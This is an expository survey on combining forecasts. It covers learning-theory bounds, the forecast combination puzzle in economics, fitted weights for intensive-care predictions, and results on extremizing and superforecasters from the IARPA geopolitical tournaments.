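| Best expert | Brier score or logarithmic penalty | constant |
| Best weights in a linear pool | Continuous ranked probability score | ln T |
| Best weights in a quasi-arithmetic pool | The pool's own score, if bounded | √T |
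| Best weights in a logarithmic pool | Logarithmic score, calibrated experts | √T × log T |

An aggregator with zero regret against the best weights still loses the information that an ordinary average loses, because when all the experts give the same forecast, any weights that add up to 1 return that forecast. To do better, the aggregator has to learn a rule that can give a forecast outside the range of the experts' forecasts.

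### How many past cases the best rule needs

Chen and Lin (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation*, asked how many past cases an aggregator needs to learn the best possible function of the forecasts. They made the task easier by assuming that all past and future cases are independent draws from the same information structure. Each past case consists of the experts' forecasts and the outcome. With high probability, the learned rule must have an expected squared distance of at most ε from the best one.

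If n experts can each give m different forecasts, there are mⁿ possible combinations of forecasts, and the best rule may need a separate answer for each. Chen and Lin proved that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, mⁿ/ε² cases are enough and at least mⁿ⁻²/ε are necessary. The table shows these orders of magnitude for m = 10 and ε = 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 percentage points.

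| Experts | Combinations of forecasts | Cases needed, at least | Cases that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 1 million |
| 5 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| 10 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

One might expect learning a combination rule to be much easier than learning the whole joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. Chen and Lin show that in general it is almost as hard. In their construction, the event has a 50% chance. If it does not happen, every combination of signals is equally likely. If it does happen, combination s has a probability of D(s), where the aggregator does not know D. By Bayes' rule, the best combined odds after combination s are

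mⁿ × D(s)

Anyone who knows the best rule can therefore work out D, and learning D takes a great many cases. The experts' calibration does not help, because Chen and Lin choose possible versions of D that differ only in how the experts' signals relate to each other, so each expert's own forecasts mean the same thing in all of them.

Conditional independence removes this difficulty, because Bordley's formula is then the best rule and only the prior is unknown. Chen and Lin show that about 1/ε² cases are enough, and at least about 1/ε are necessary, for any number of experts and possible forecasts. With ε = 0.01, that is between 100 and 10,000 cases, again ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

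The number of past cases needed does not depend on the number of experts, which is surprising because a small error in the prior can badly distort a large panel's combined forecast. Estimating the prior precisely enough to be safe for every possible set of forecasts would take a number of cases that grows with n², but the aggregator only needs to be accurate on average. She can try different values of the prior in the formula and keep the one with the best Brier score on past cases. With only one number to choose, she is unlikely to pick a value that fits those cases by luck and then fails on new ones.

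If every expert's evidence is strong, the required number falls to about 1/ε for a large enough panel. The aggregator can then mostly count the forecasts above and below the prior. The required number also falls to about 1/ε if every expert's evidence is very weak, because the forecasts then stay close to the prior and reveal it.

These results explain why a theoretically worse rule can perform better in practice. An aggregator with a hundred past cases cannot learn a separate answer for each of 100,000 combinations of forecasts, but it may be able to learn five weights. Even a few weights can be too many to learn from a short record, which is one suspected reason equal weights do so well in economic forecasting.

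### What forecasts reveal without outcomes

Sometimes the aggregator has a long record of forecasts but no outcomes, perhaps because the outcomes take years to arrive. Guo, Li and Mu (2026) show in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* that the aggregator can still learn a great deal from calibrated forecasts by looking at them together. Their example has two calibrated experts who forecast rain over a long period.

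| Days | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Share of days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from the other two. Expert 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Expert 1 says 1/3 throughout the first and middle thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days overall. The rainy days in the first third already make up that total, so it never rains in the middle third. The same reasoning gives 2/3 for the last third.

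Suppose someone wants to prepare for rain whenever its chance is above 50%. Following either expert alone leads to the right choice on 67% of days, and using both raises this to 78%. No average of the two forecasts could achieve this, because both experts say 1/3 in the middle third, where the correct forecast is 0.

The forecasts usually don't determine the answer so completely. The aggregator knows how often each combination of forecasts occurs, but not how often the event happens given that combination. Each expert's calibration gives one linear equation for every forecast that expert uses, and many sets of frequencies may satisfy all the equations. For instance, if two experts always report 50%, the aggregator can infer only that the event happens half the time.

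Guo, Li and Mu therefore look for the decision rule with the highest payoff in the worst case the equations allow. A linear program can find it. If the experts are perfectly calibrated, the rule's guaranteed payoff is at least as high as the payoff from following the best single expert, because the payoff from following a given expert is then the same in every case the equations allow.

Sometimes calibration alone guarantees no more than following the better expert would earn. In another example, one expert reports 1/3 or 2/3 and the other reports 1/6 or 3/4. One action pays 3 if the event happens, and the alternative pays 1 if it does not. Someone who knows the prior and knows that the signals are conditionally independent can earn an average of 5/3, or about 1.67. Calibration alone guarantees 23/14, or about 1.64, the same as following the second expert. The two reports together contain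 useful information, but calibration is not enough to use it safely.

An aggregator who must act while forecasts are still arriving can estimate how often each combination of forecasts occurs and recalculate the rule each day. If the combinations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the experts are perfectly calibrated, the total shortfall against the worst-case benchmark over T days grows in proportion to √T.

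Without a fixed distribution, no method can ensure that the average shortfall disappears. Suppose both experts say 50% every day for the first third of a period of T days. In the second third, one says 0% every day while the other still says 50%, and they swap in the last third. If both are calibrated, it must have rained every day in the first third. If they say 100% instead of 0%, it never rained in the first third. The aggregator can't tell the two cases apart until the first third is over, so any method makes at least T/6 more mistakes than the benchmark in one of them.

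If the aggregator sees each outcome, she can run a separate copy of exponential weights for every combination of forecasts. Her decisions eventually do as well as those of the best rule that uses all the forecasts together. But the regret grows with the square root of the number of combinations, so large panels of experts need very long records of past forecasts and outcomes.

### Building a better calibrated expert

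A decision rule suits one decision, but a hospital may want a forecast that doctors can use for many different treatments. Wei Tang and Hanrui Zhang study this problem in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*. Their aggregator knows what each expert forecasts for each type of case but not the risk for any type. The combined forecast must be calibrated whatever those risks are, and it should be at least as useful as a chosen expert's for every decision.

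In the earlier example with three types of patient, the aggregator worked out the risk for type B from one doctor's forecast for types A and B and another's for type A alone. This works because subtracting the two groups, written as lists of zeros and ones, leaves type B:

(1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 0)

In general, the aggregator can calculate a group's average risk with certainty only if it can produce that group's list by adding and subtracting multiples of the experts' lists. A new calibrated expert is a way of dividing the patients into such groups.

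Randomization matters because a group may include only a fraction of the patients of some type. Suppose one doctor always reports the overall average of 40%. Another reports 60% for type A and 20% for type C, and tosses a coin between the two for type B. The lists are now (1, 1, 1) for the 40% forecast, (1, ½, 0) for 60% and (0, ½, 1) for 20%. Combining these can give only two lists of zeros and ones, (1, 1, 1) with all the patients and (0, 0, 0) with none. If every type must get a fixed forecast, the only one sure to be calibrated is therefore 40% for everybody. If the forecast may be random, the aggregator can copy the second doctor, coin toss included, and tell most high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

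When forecasts can be random, Tang and Zhang's algorithm finds a calibrated forecast that no other obtainable forecast improves on for every decision. It runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only as a power of the size of the problem. For a given proper score, such as the Brier score, they can also get as close as they like to the best obtainable result in polynomial time.

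With fixed forecasts, the aggregator has to search for lists made up only of zeros and ones. Tang and Zhang prove their NP-hardness result by showing that this search can be as hard as subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can even get arbitrarily close, in percentage terms, to the lowest obtainable Brier score.

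The efficient method may therefore give different forecasts to two patients with identical records. A hospital that wants one stable forecast for each type of patient may have to search a very large number of possible groupings or accept a less informative forecast.

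## Why equal weights are hard to beat in economic forecasting

Economists have been learning weights from past forecasts since 1969, when J. M. Bates and Clive Granger published a formula for the best weights. In practice, a plain average often does as well or better, even though it ignores how accurate each forecaster has been. Most of the evidence concerns *point forecasts*, single numbers such as next quarter's growth rate. Researchers usually score them by mean squared error.

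### The best weights and the cost of estimating them

Suppose two forecasts are unbiased, which means that the errors of each average zero. Let the errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. If the first forecast gets weight w and the second 1 − w, the combined error has the variance

w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives Bates and Granger's weight:

w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

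*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) gives the version for any number of forecasts, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of the forecast errors.

Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.6. The covariance is then 0.72, and the best weight on the first forecast is (1.44 − 0.72)/(1 + 1.44 − 1.44) = 0.72. With that weight, the combined error variance is about 0.92, compared with 0.97 for equal weights and 1 for the better forecast alone. Someone who knew the best weight could therefore reduce the error variance by about 5% compared with equal weights.

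Using a weight w other than the optimal w* adds D(w − w*)² to the lowest possible variance, where D is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Here D is 1 and equal weights differ from w* by 0.22, so they add 0.22², or about 0.048. Estimating the weight also adds variance. If the forecast errors are normally distributed and independent over time, fitting the weight to T past forecasts adds 0.92/(T − 2) on average. The estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only after about 21 past forecasts, which is more than five years of quarterly data. Even after 40, estimation error still cancels half of the possible gain.

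The possible gain depends heavily on how the errors are correlated. The table keeps the standard deviations at 1 and 1.2.

| Correlation | Best weight on the better forecast | Lowest error variance | Error variance, equal weights | Possible gain | Past forecasts needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 3% | 32 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 5% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 15% | 8 |

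The largest gain over equal weights requires a negative weight on the less accurate forecast. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, equal weights are best. If their errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.1 and a correlation of 0.6, the best weights reduce error variance by only 1.4%, and an aggregator would need 72 past forecasts, or 18 years of quarterly data, to estimate weights that do as well as equal weights.

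Estimating weights adds more error when the panel is larger. Under the same assumptions, fitting weights for n forecasters on T observations raises the expected error variance above its minimum by a fraction (n − 1)/(T − n). For ten forecasters and 40 quarters, the increase is 30%.

Bates and Granger's own example shows how little the weights can matter. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) reprints its monthly forecasts of airline passenger miles in 1953. Two statistical methods had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and the simple average of their forecasts had an error of 150. The best fixed weights in hindsight, about 47.5% and 52.5%, would have lowered this only to 149.9.

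### The forecast combination puzzle

Stock and Watson (2004) named the puzzle in *Combination Forecasts of Output Growth in a Seven-Country Data Set*. Using quarterly data from 1959 to 1999, they made a separate forecast from each of up to 73 predictors per country. These forecasts were unstable over time and across countries, and on average they did worse than an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values. Combinations of them often did better than the autoregression. The most successful combinations, such as the mean, depended least on how well each forecast had done recently.

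According to Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, Stock and Watson used the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding in applied work that simple combinations did better than elaborate ones that adapt their weights to past performance. The pattern has exceptions. In *The Combination of Forecasts*, Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two were more accurate overall than the unweighted average.

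### Competing explanations

Estimation error is the most thoroughly studied explanation. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis examined the case where equal weights are best. Estimating the weights then raises the mean squared error by roughly the average squared difference between the estimated-weight and equal-weight forecasts. They concluded that this effect is not large but is enough to explain the forecast combination puzzle. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, point out that this result assumes equal weights are best, but the puzzle also appears when they are not.

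Gerda Claeskens and colleagues point out that the derivation of the "optimal" weights treats them as fixed numbers, although an aggregator has to estimate them from random data. Suppose two forecasts each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, so that equal weights give a combined error variance of 0.8. If the estimated weight on the first forecast is 20% half of the time and 80% the other half, independently of the next errors, it averages the optimal 50%, but the combined error variance rises to 0.872. The combination can also be biased when neither forecast is, for example if the first forecast tends to get more weight when it is too high.

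Graham Elliott examined how much the best weights could improve on equal weights. According to Qian and colleagues, he searched over the possible variances and covariances of the forecast errors and found that the maximum gain is often small enough for estimation error to outweigh it. His result and Smith and Wallis's support each other, because a small loss from estimating the weights can make equal weights the better choice only if the possible gain is also small.

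Frazier and colleagues study why statistical tests rarely find a difference between combinations. The error variance is almost flat near the best weights, so even quite different weights give similar accuracy, and ordinary variation in the forecasts hides the difference. In one simulation, a quantity depends on its two previous values, and each of two models uses only one of them. The best weight on the first model is 25%. A standard test of whether estimated weights beat equal weights detected the improvement less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. When the fixed weights were the best, the test almost never rejected them, although it should have done so about 5% of the time.

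Their remedy is to estimate the models and the weights together instead of fitting the models first. For forecasts of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, this removed the puzzle. But it requires control over the models, which an aggregator of other people's forecasts doesn't have. Weak tests also explain only why researchers so often fail to find an advantage for estimated weights, while estimation error explains why the average should forecast better.

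Qian and colleagues argue that researchers often mix up two goals. Sometimes one forecast already uses nearly all the available information, and the aggregator can at best match it. In other cases, the forecasts contain different information, and a combination can beat them all. Trying to match the best of K forecasts over T periods adds unavoidable error of order (ln K)/T, while trying to match the best weights adds about K ln(1 + T/K)/T when T is greater than K². With ten forecasts and 200 periods, the second error is about 13 times the first, ignoring constants. An aggregator who pursues the best weights when one forecast already uses nearly all the available information therefore takes on the larger error with no benefit.

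Equal weights are also risky in that situation. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a predictable part and random noise, with equal variances. One forecaster predicts the predictable part perfectly, and the other always reports the long-run mean. Averaging their forecasts halves the first forecaster's predicted deviations from the mean and raises the mean squared error 25% above that forecaster's own. Qian and colleagues therefore propose a method that treats the simple average as one more candidate forecast, so that the aggregator can move towards or away from it as the record grows.

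They also mention three reasons why the average may look better in economics than elsewhere. When the economy changes, weights that fit the old data may no longer be good. Researchers and professional forecasters usually discard poor models before anyone combines the forecasts, so those that remain are similarly accurate. And people may not draw attention to the average when it does badly.

### Surveys and competitions

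Forecasting competitions provide a broader test because they cover many kinds of data. Wang and colleagues report that the simple average beat the individual methods in Spyros Makridakis's first competition, which covered 1,001 series. In the later M4 competition, an equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth for point forecasts. Wang and colleagues also describe work by Véronique Genre and colleagues on professional forecasts of economic growth and unemployment, where few weighting schemes beat the average. Qian and colleagues add that the gains over the average became unclear when the data included a period of financial crisis.

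More recently, Liu and Vasnev tested estimated weights on unemployment forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. They chose six forecasters who had answered at least 70 of the 80 surveys from 2000 to 2019, updated the weights each quarter, and scored the combined forecasts from 2006 onwards. The forecasts using estimated weights had a mean squared error 3% higher than the equal-weight average. By the formula above, fitting six weights should add about 28% to the lowest possible error variance at the start of this test and about 7% at the end. These two figures are only a rough guide, because the forecasters' errors were not independent over time.

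Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, tried to get more from a short record by limiting how far the weights can move. Their method chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the following as small as possible:

f(Σ wᵢ²(xᵢ − x̄)²) + λ × (distance of the weights from the starting weights)

Here xᵢ is expert i's current forecast, x̄ is the average forecast, and f is either the identity or a logarithm. The starting weights come from past accuracy. The first term reduces the weight of forecasts far from the average, while the second keeps the weights close to their starting values. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and the researchers choose it by testing different values on past data.

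Suppose three economists forecast growth of 1%, 2% and 6%. Suppose also that f is the identity, λ is 4, and the distance is the sum of squared differences. With equal starting weights, the final weights are 31%, 50% and 19%, and the combined forecast is about 2.5%, below the simple average of 3%. If the third economist has a better record and starts with a weight of 50%, with 25% for each of the others, her final weight is 25% and the combined forecast is 2.7%.

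Su and colleagues tested the method on the leading teams' sales forecasts in the M5 competition, which used Walmart data, and on the professional survey from 2000 to 2025. The table shows the change in root-mean-square error, scaled to make different series comparable, relative to the simple average. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | M5, 5 teams | M5, 15 teams | M5, 50 teams | GDP growth | Unemployment | Inflation |
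|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from past error variances | −0.2% | −1.0% | −1.7% | +0.3% | −4.2% | +3.7% |
| Same, with one shared correlation | +0.8% | −2.3% | −4.2% | +0.5% | +0.4% | +2.2% |
| Regression without limits on the weights | +24% | +166% | +115% | +72% | +67% | +43% |
| Regularized weights | −2.3% | −4.5% | −6.2% | −4.1% | −5.7% | −2.5% |

The unrestricted regression did worst of all with 20 teams, when it had to fit 20 weights from 21 days of forecasts. Its error was more than six times that of the average. Weights based only on past performance helped with the sales forecasts but usually lost to the average in the survey, where forecasters join and drop out, leaving incomplete records.

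The regularized method gives less weight to someone who disagrees with the group, even though that person may have valuable private evidence. A good record only partly offsets this weakness, as with the third economist's 25%.

### Correcting the average instead of the weights

A record can also reveal errors that all the forecasters share, which no weights that add up to 1 can remove. Liu and Vasnev noticed that the average's errors in the 1953 airline data tended to keep the same sign from one month to the next, with a correlation of about 0.54. They therefore add half of the last error to the next forecast:

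corrected forecast = average forecast + 0.5 × (last outcome − last average forecast)

The correction lowered the mean squared error from 150 to 103, a larger improvement than averaging had achieved. For errors with a constant variance and a correlation ρ between successive periods, it multiplies the error variance by 1.25 − ρ, so it helps when ρ is above 0.25 and hurts when it is below.

For the six unemployment forecasters, the same correction cut the average's mean squared error by 49%. With the correction, the estimated weights had an error 41% lower than the uncorrected average's, which was less than the corrected average's improvement. Estimating the weights and the correction together gave an improvement of 47%.

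Most of this gain is not available in real time. Economists forecast the next quarter before they know the outcome of the current one, so the aggregator cannot yet calculate the last error. Over the whole survey except the pandemic years, the best fixed correction would have cut the root-mean-square error for unemployment by 14% if the aggregator had known that error. Using the forecasters' estimates of the current quarter in place of the outcome reduces the gain to 5%, and using only published outcomes reduces it to 1%. For GDP growth and industrial production, the gain falls from 15% to almost nothing under either restriction. The correction is also risky. During the pandemic, it carried the huge unemployment errors of 2020 into the following forecasts.

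One likely reason for the persistent errors, which Liu and Vasnev mention, is that the average professional forecast reacts too little to news. Earlier research found this even though individual forecasters typically react too much. It fits the result that averaging gives private evidence too little weight. When news reaches forecasters gradually, the average can lag for several quarters, whatever weights the aggregator uses.

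### When fitted weights win

*Which Model, For Which Variable?* (Fracarolli and Riezler, November 2026) has far more data for each weight than any economic survey. Fracarolli and Riezler forecast 94 measurements of intensive-care patients, such as heart rate and blood lactate, over the next 24 hours. They used five databases of about 4,200 to 64,000 patients each and combined 14 models, with a separate set of weights for each measurement. They chose their main method before looking at the test data.

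| Combination | Change in mean squared error from the best single model |
|---|---|
| Best model for each measurement | −3.8% |
| Regression without limits on the weights | −4.9% |
| Equal weights on the five best models for each measurement | −7.0% |
| One set of fitted weights for all measurements | −7.1% |
| Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, by past rank | −7.9% |
| Fitted weights for each measurement | −8.7% |

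The fitted weights beat every fixed rule, but they beat the best one by less than one percentage point. That rule also uses past accuracy, which determines its ranking. Much of the benefit came from finding out which models suit each measurement, and the exact weights added less.

Fracarolli and Riezler attribute the difference from economics to the number of observations per weight, but they stress that the weights also had to be limited. Their weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1. For measurements with few observations, the method also moved the weights towards the ranking rule. With 500 observations, the fitted weights and the ranking rule counted equally. The regression had none of these limits, and on one database its combination was worse than the best single model. The models' errors had average correlations of 0.82 to 0.87, which makes it hard to tell from limited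 data which model should get the weight.

The smallest database illustrates estimation error. While developing the method, the researchers fitted weights on half of the validation data and scored them on the other half. The improvement ranged from 1.2% to 11.2% depending on how they divided the patients. It varied much less on the three large databases.

Fracarolli and Riezler later added a model based on decision trees, which was the best single model on all five databases. Fitted weights still improved on it by 2.9% to 5.9%, although the result on one database could be due to chance. Equal weights on all the models never significantly beat it, and their error was slightly higher on four of the five databases. Equal weighting did poorly here because the pool contained one strong model and many weaker ones, whereas professional economists tend to be closer in accuracy.

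Estimation error explains both this result and the economic evidence. With 14 models and 10,000 independent observations, fitting the weights would add only about 0.1% to the lowest possible error variance, so even a small possible gain is worth pursuing. Successive observations of the same patient are not independent, so the actual increase is larger, but still far below the 30% for ten forecasters and 40 quarters. The bounds on hindsight regret also cover fitted weights, but they are too loose to predict which method will do better when the difference is only a few percent.

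The worst-case theorems don't apply to point forecasts with a long record. Their lower bounds rely on situations that an aggregator who sees only the forecasts cannot tell apart, and past outcomes can help to distinguish those situations. The consistency conditions don't help to choose the weights either, because linear pools preserve unanimity and fail external Bayesianity whether their weights are equal or unequal.

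## What national-security forecasting tournaments showed

Economic forecasters usually report single numbers, but political forecasting offers a large body of evidence on combining probabilities. This evidence comes from forecasting tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research branch of the American intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, 2023) reports totals of over 20,000 forecasters, 500 questions and a million forecasts.

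### How the tournament worked

Five university-based groups competed. Each recruited its own forecasters and chose how to question them and combine their answers, and IARPA scored every group the same way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe the competition as a test of whether anyone can improve political judgment and how. The Good Judgment Project won and did better than the simple average of the crowd. *Forecasting Tournaments* credits this to training, to teams and markets that rewarded careful thinking, to elite groups of top forecasters, and to better combination rules.

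*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the project's first two years. The project began the first year with 2,246 participants and the second with 1,648, all with at least a bachelor's degree. They forecast 199 political outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, and participants could revise their forecasts at any time. The project paid them a fixed sum regardless of accuracy and listed the best scores on leader boards.

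The tournament used the version of the Brier score that doubles the scores for yes-or-no questions, so someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would cause a death by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, even though trained teams were more accurate over the whole tournament.

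### How the project combined its forecasts

The project's best algorithm gave forecasters different weights, discounted old forecasts and extremized the result. Satopää and colleagues later rebuilt these steps as separate modules to find out what each contributes. Their aggregator first keeps only the most recent forecasts, and at least three of them. Each remaining forecaster then gets a weight proportional to

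(accuracy)^u × (frequency of updating)^v

Accuracy is 1 minus the forecaster's average Brier score on the ordinary scale, and newcomers get 0.75, the accuracy of someone who always says 50%. The frequency of updating is relative to the most active forecaster. The exponents u and v lie between 0 and 1. The aggregator converts the forecasts with the inverse of Φ, the scale that the partial-information model uses, takes their weighted average m, and reports

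p* = Φ(a + b × m)

The slope b controls the extremizing, and the constant a moves every forecast up or down. If b is 1.5 and a is 0, an average of 70% becomes 78% and one of 30% becomes 22%. If a is −0.3, the same averages become 69% and 14%. The constant is useful because most political changes that people ask about do not happen. To test the method, Satopää and colleagues left out one question at a time, fitted all five parameters to the other questions, and forecast the omitted one.

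The last step, recalibration, contributed most of the improvement. Used alone on an equally weighted average, it performed at least as well as the combinations that used weighting or recency, apart from a slight loss of information. In the full algorithm, it produced nearly all the reduction in bias and most of the gain in information, while recency and weighting reduced random error. Recalibration sometimes added random error to forecasts made long before the outcome, probably because it had fitted chance patterns in the data.

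The small benefit from weighting resembles the forecast combination puzzle in economics, but it may have a different cause. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants in the same tournament, reports that skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so past records were informative, but the formula makes little use of them. Forecasters with Brier scores of 0.08 and 0.19 have accuracies of 0.92 and 0.81, so the better one gets at most 14% more weight. Updating can matter much more, since someone who updates eight times can get eight times the weight of someone who updates once.

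Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used only one parameter. Their rule extremizes the equally weighted logarithmic pool:

ln(p*/(1 − p*)) = a × (average of the experts' log-odds)

With a = 1 this is the ordinary pool, and with a = 2 an average of 70% becomes 84%. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 political events by over 1,300 experts. Because it has only one parameter, it is unlikely to overfit, which matters with only 69 outcomes. But it always pushes the average away from 50%, even when the prior is far from 50%.

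### Training, teams and selection

A good combined forecast can come from a good combination rule or from good forecasters. Mellers and colleagues could separate these effects because they randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for the base rate in similar past cases, average several estimates, and avoid common errors such as overconfidence. Team members shared news and criticized one another's reasoning, but each person made a separate forecast.

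The project also put the best 2% of the first year's forecasters, 60 people it called *superforecasters*, into five elite teams for the second year. The table gives average second-year scores for individual forecasts, before any combination, on the tournament's doubled scale.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
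| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Teamwork helped more than training, and both helped in most periods. These findings are fairly secure because forecasters were randomly assigned. The superforecasters' advantage is harder to interpret because the project selected them for accuracy, gave them skilled teammates and raised their status. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in ordinary teams. Luck alone cannot explain their results. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they kept their accuracy for two years in a row, whereas lucky forecasters would have fallen back towards the average in the second year.

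For forecasts made 30 days before the outcome, Satopää and colleagues found that averaging untrained individuals' probabilities lowered the expected Brier score by about 0.05 on the ordinary scale. Also at 30 days, a typical superforecaster scored 0.08 and a typical untrained individual 0.19, a difference of 0.11. The gain from finding and organizing skilled people was therefore about twice the gain from averaging. Doing both gains less than the sum of the two, because superforecasters' forecasts contain less random error for averaging to remove.

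### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, asked why some forecasters were more accurate than others. Their method distinguishes systematic error (bias), random error (noise) and lack of information. They explain noise with an event that happens if two fair coins both land heads. One forecaster sees only the first coin and reports 50% if it shows heads and 0% otherwise. Another also sees an unrelated coin that she mistakes for the second, so she reports 100% if both coins she sees show heads and 0% otherwise.

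Both forecasters correctly report 25% on average, and both sets of forecasts have a covariance of 0.0625 with the outcome. For the forecaster who sees one coin, the variance of the forecasts is also 0.0625, since a calibrated forecaster's variance must equal that covariance. The other forecaster's variance is 0.1875, of which 0.125 is noise.

The full model extends the partial-information model. If Z* is the total that decides the event and Z is the forecaster's reading of it, then

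- bias is the mean of Z minus the mean of Z*;
- information is the covariance of Z and Z*;
- noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

The forecaster reports Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), which would be correct if she had no bias or noise. The model requires that she be unaware of both, because if she knew about them she would correct for them, and they could not then be detected from the forecasts alone.

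Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days, and worded each so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The effect of reducing bias depends on how much noise remains, so they calculated each improvement's contribution in all six possible orders and averaged the results. The last three columns show how much of the comparison group's expected Brier score each improvement removed for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome.

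| Comparison | Brier scores | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people working alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Joining a team, untrained | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Joining a team, trained | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Trained teams against superforecasters | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

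(The groups answered different sets of questions, so their scores vary between rows. The percentages are estimates from the model and do not exactly match the observed changes.)

Noise reduction contributed the most in every row. This is surprising for the training, which the project designed to remove biases. Satopää and colleagues suggest that the training helped people translate vague hunches into consistent numbers. They also estimate that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' scores by about half, while either removing all bias or supplying all the missing information would cut them by about a quarter.

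The noise term could also include systematic effects that the model leaves out. Satopää and colleagues recovered the right values from simulated data even when the data violated some of the model's assumptions, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

### When extremizing helped

In theory, extremizing should help most when forecasters have separate evidence. Satopää and colleagues tested this by drawing crowds of ten that mixed members of one team with people who had worked alone. They compared ordinary averages with a rule based on the partial-information model that allows for some noise. The rule uses a prior of 50% and usually extremizes. It did well when most of the ten had worked alone, but when almost all of them came from the same team, it did worse than a plain average taken on the inverse-Φ scale. Teammates had already shared their evidence, so the rule treated their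 remaining random differences as private information.

In their paper on the partial-information model, Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing, because each member knows a lot and shares it with the others. They also found that forecasts from people who rated their own expertise highly seemed to need less extremizing. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) uses such self-ratings in a model that tracks a crowd's beliefs as its members update at irregular intervals.

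These results fit the theorems on overlapping evidence, but extremizing also helped for a different reason. Only about 19% of the changes in question happened, while the model's bias estimate for untrained individuals implies that someone with no evidence would have put the chance of change at 33%. Moving low forecasts away from 50% corrects this bias even if everyone has the same evidence. For forecasts made long before the outcome, the rule based on the partial-information model gained more from reducing bias than from combining information. Nearer the outcome, it gained more from combining information, because more news had come out and attentive forecasters knew things that others did not. An extremizing factor fitted to the whole tournament therefore corrects for both private evidence and a misjudged base rate, and it may not suit questions where change is more common.

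### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The tournament gives some support to averaging log-odds rather than probabilities, a choice that users of public forecasting forums often debate. When Satopää and colleagues tried their partial-information model on superforecasters' forecasts, the logarithmic pool scored slightly better than the linear pool, mostly because it better separated events that happened from events that did not. Calibration changed little.

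For untrained individuals, the gap between the two kinds of average was clearer. Averaging their probabilities lowered the expected Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but raised it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. Averaging on the inverse-Φ scale, which behaves much like log-odds, avoided nearly all of that increase. Turner and colleagues (2014) compared several ways of correcting and averaging judgments in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*. The best of the simpler models recalibrated each person's forecast and then averaged in log-odds. It improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging and did better on 86% of the problems. Much of that gain may come from the recalibration rather than the log-odds scale.

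Among superforecasters, however, Satopää and colleagues found no significant differences between the one-off statistical rules they tested, including log-odds averages. Log-odds averages also need a safeguard against forecasts of 0% and 100%, which tournament participants gave too often. When participants said 100% in the first fifth of a question's duration, they were right only about 70% of the time.

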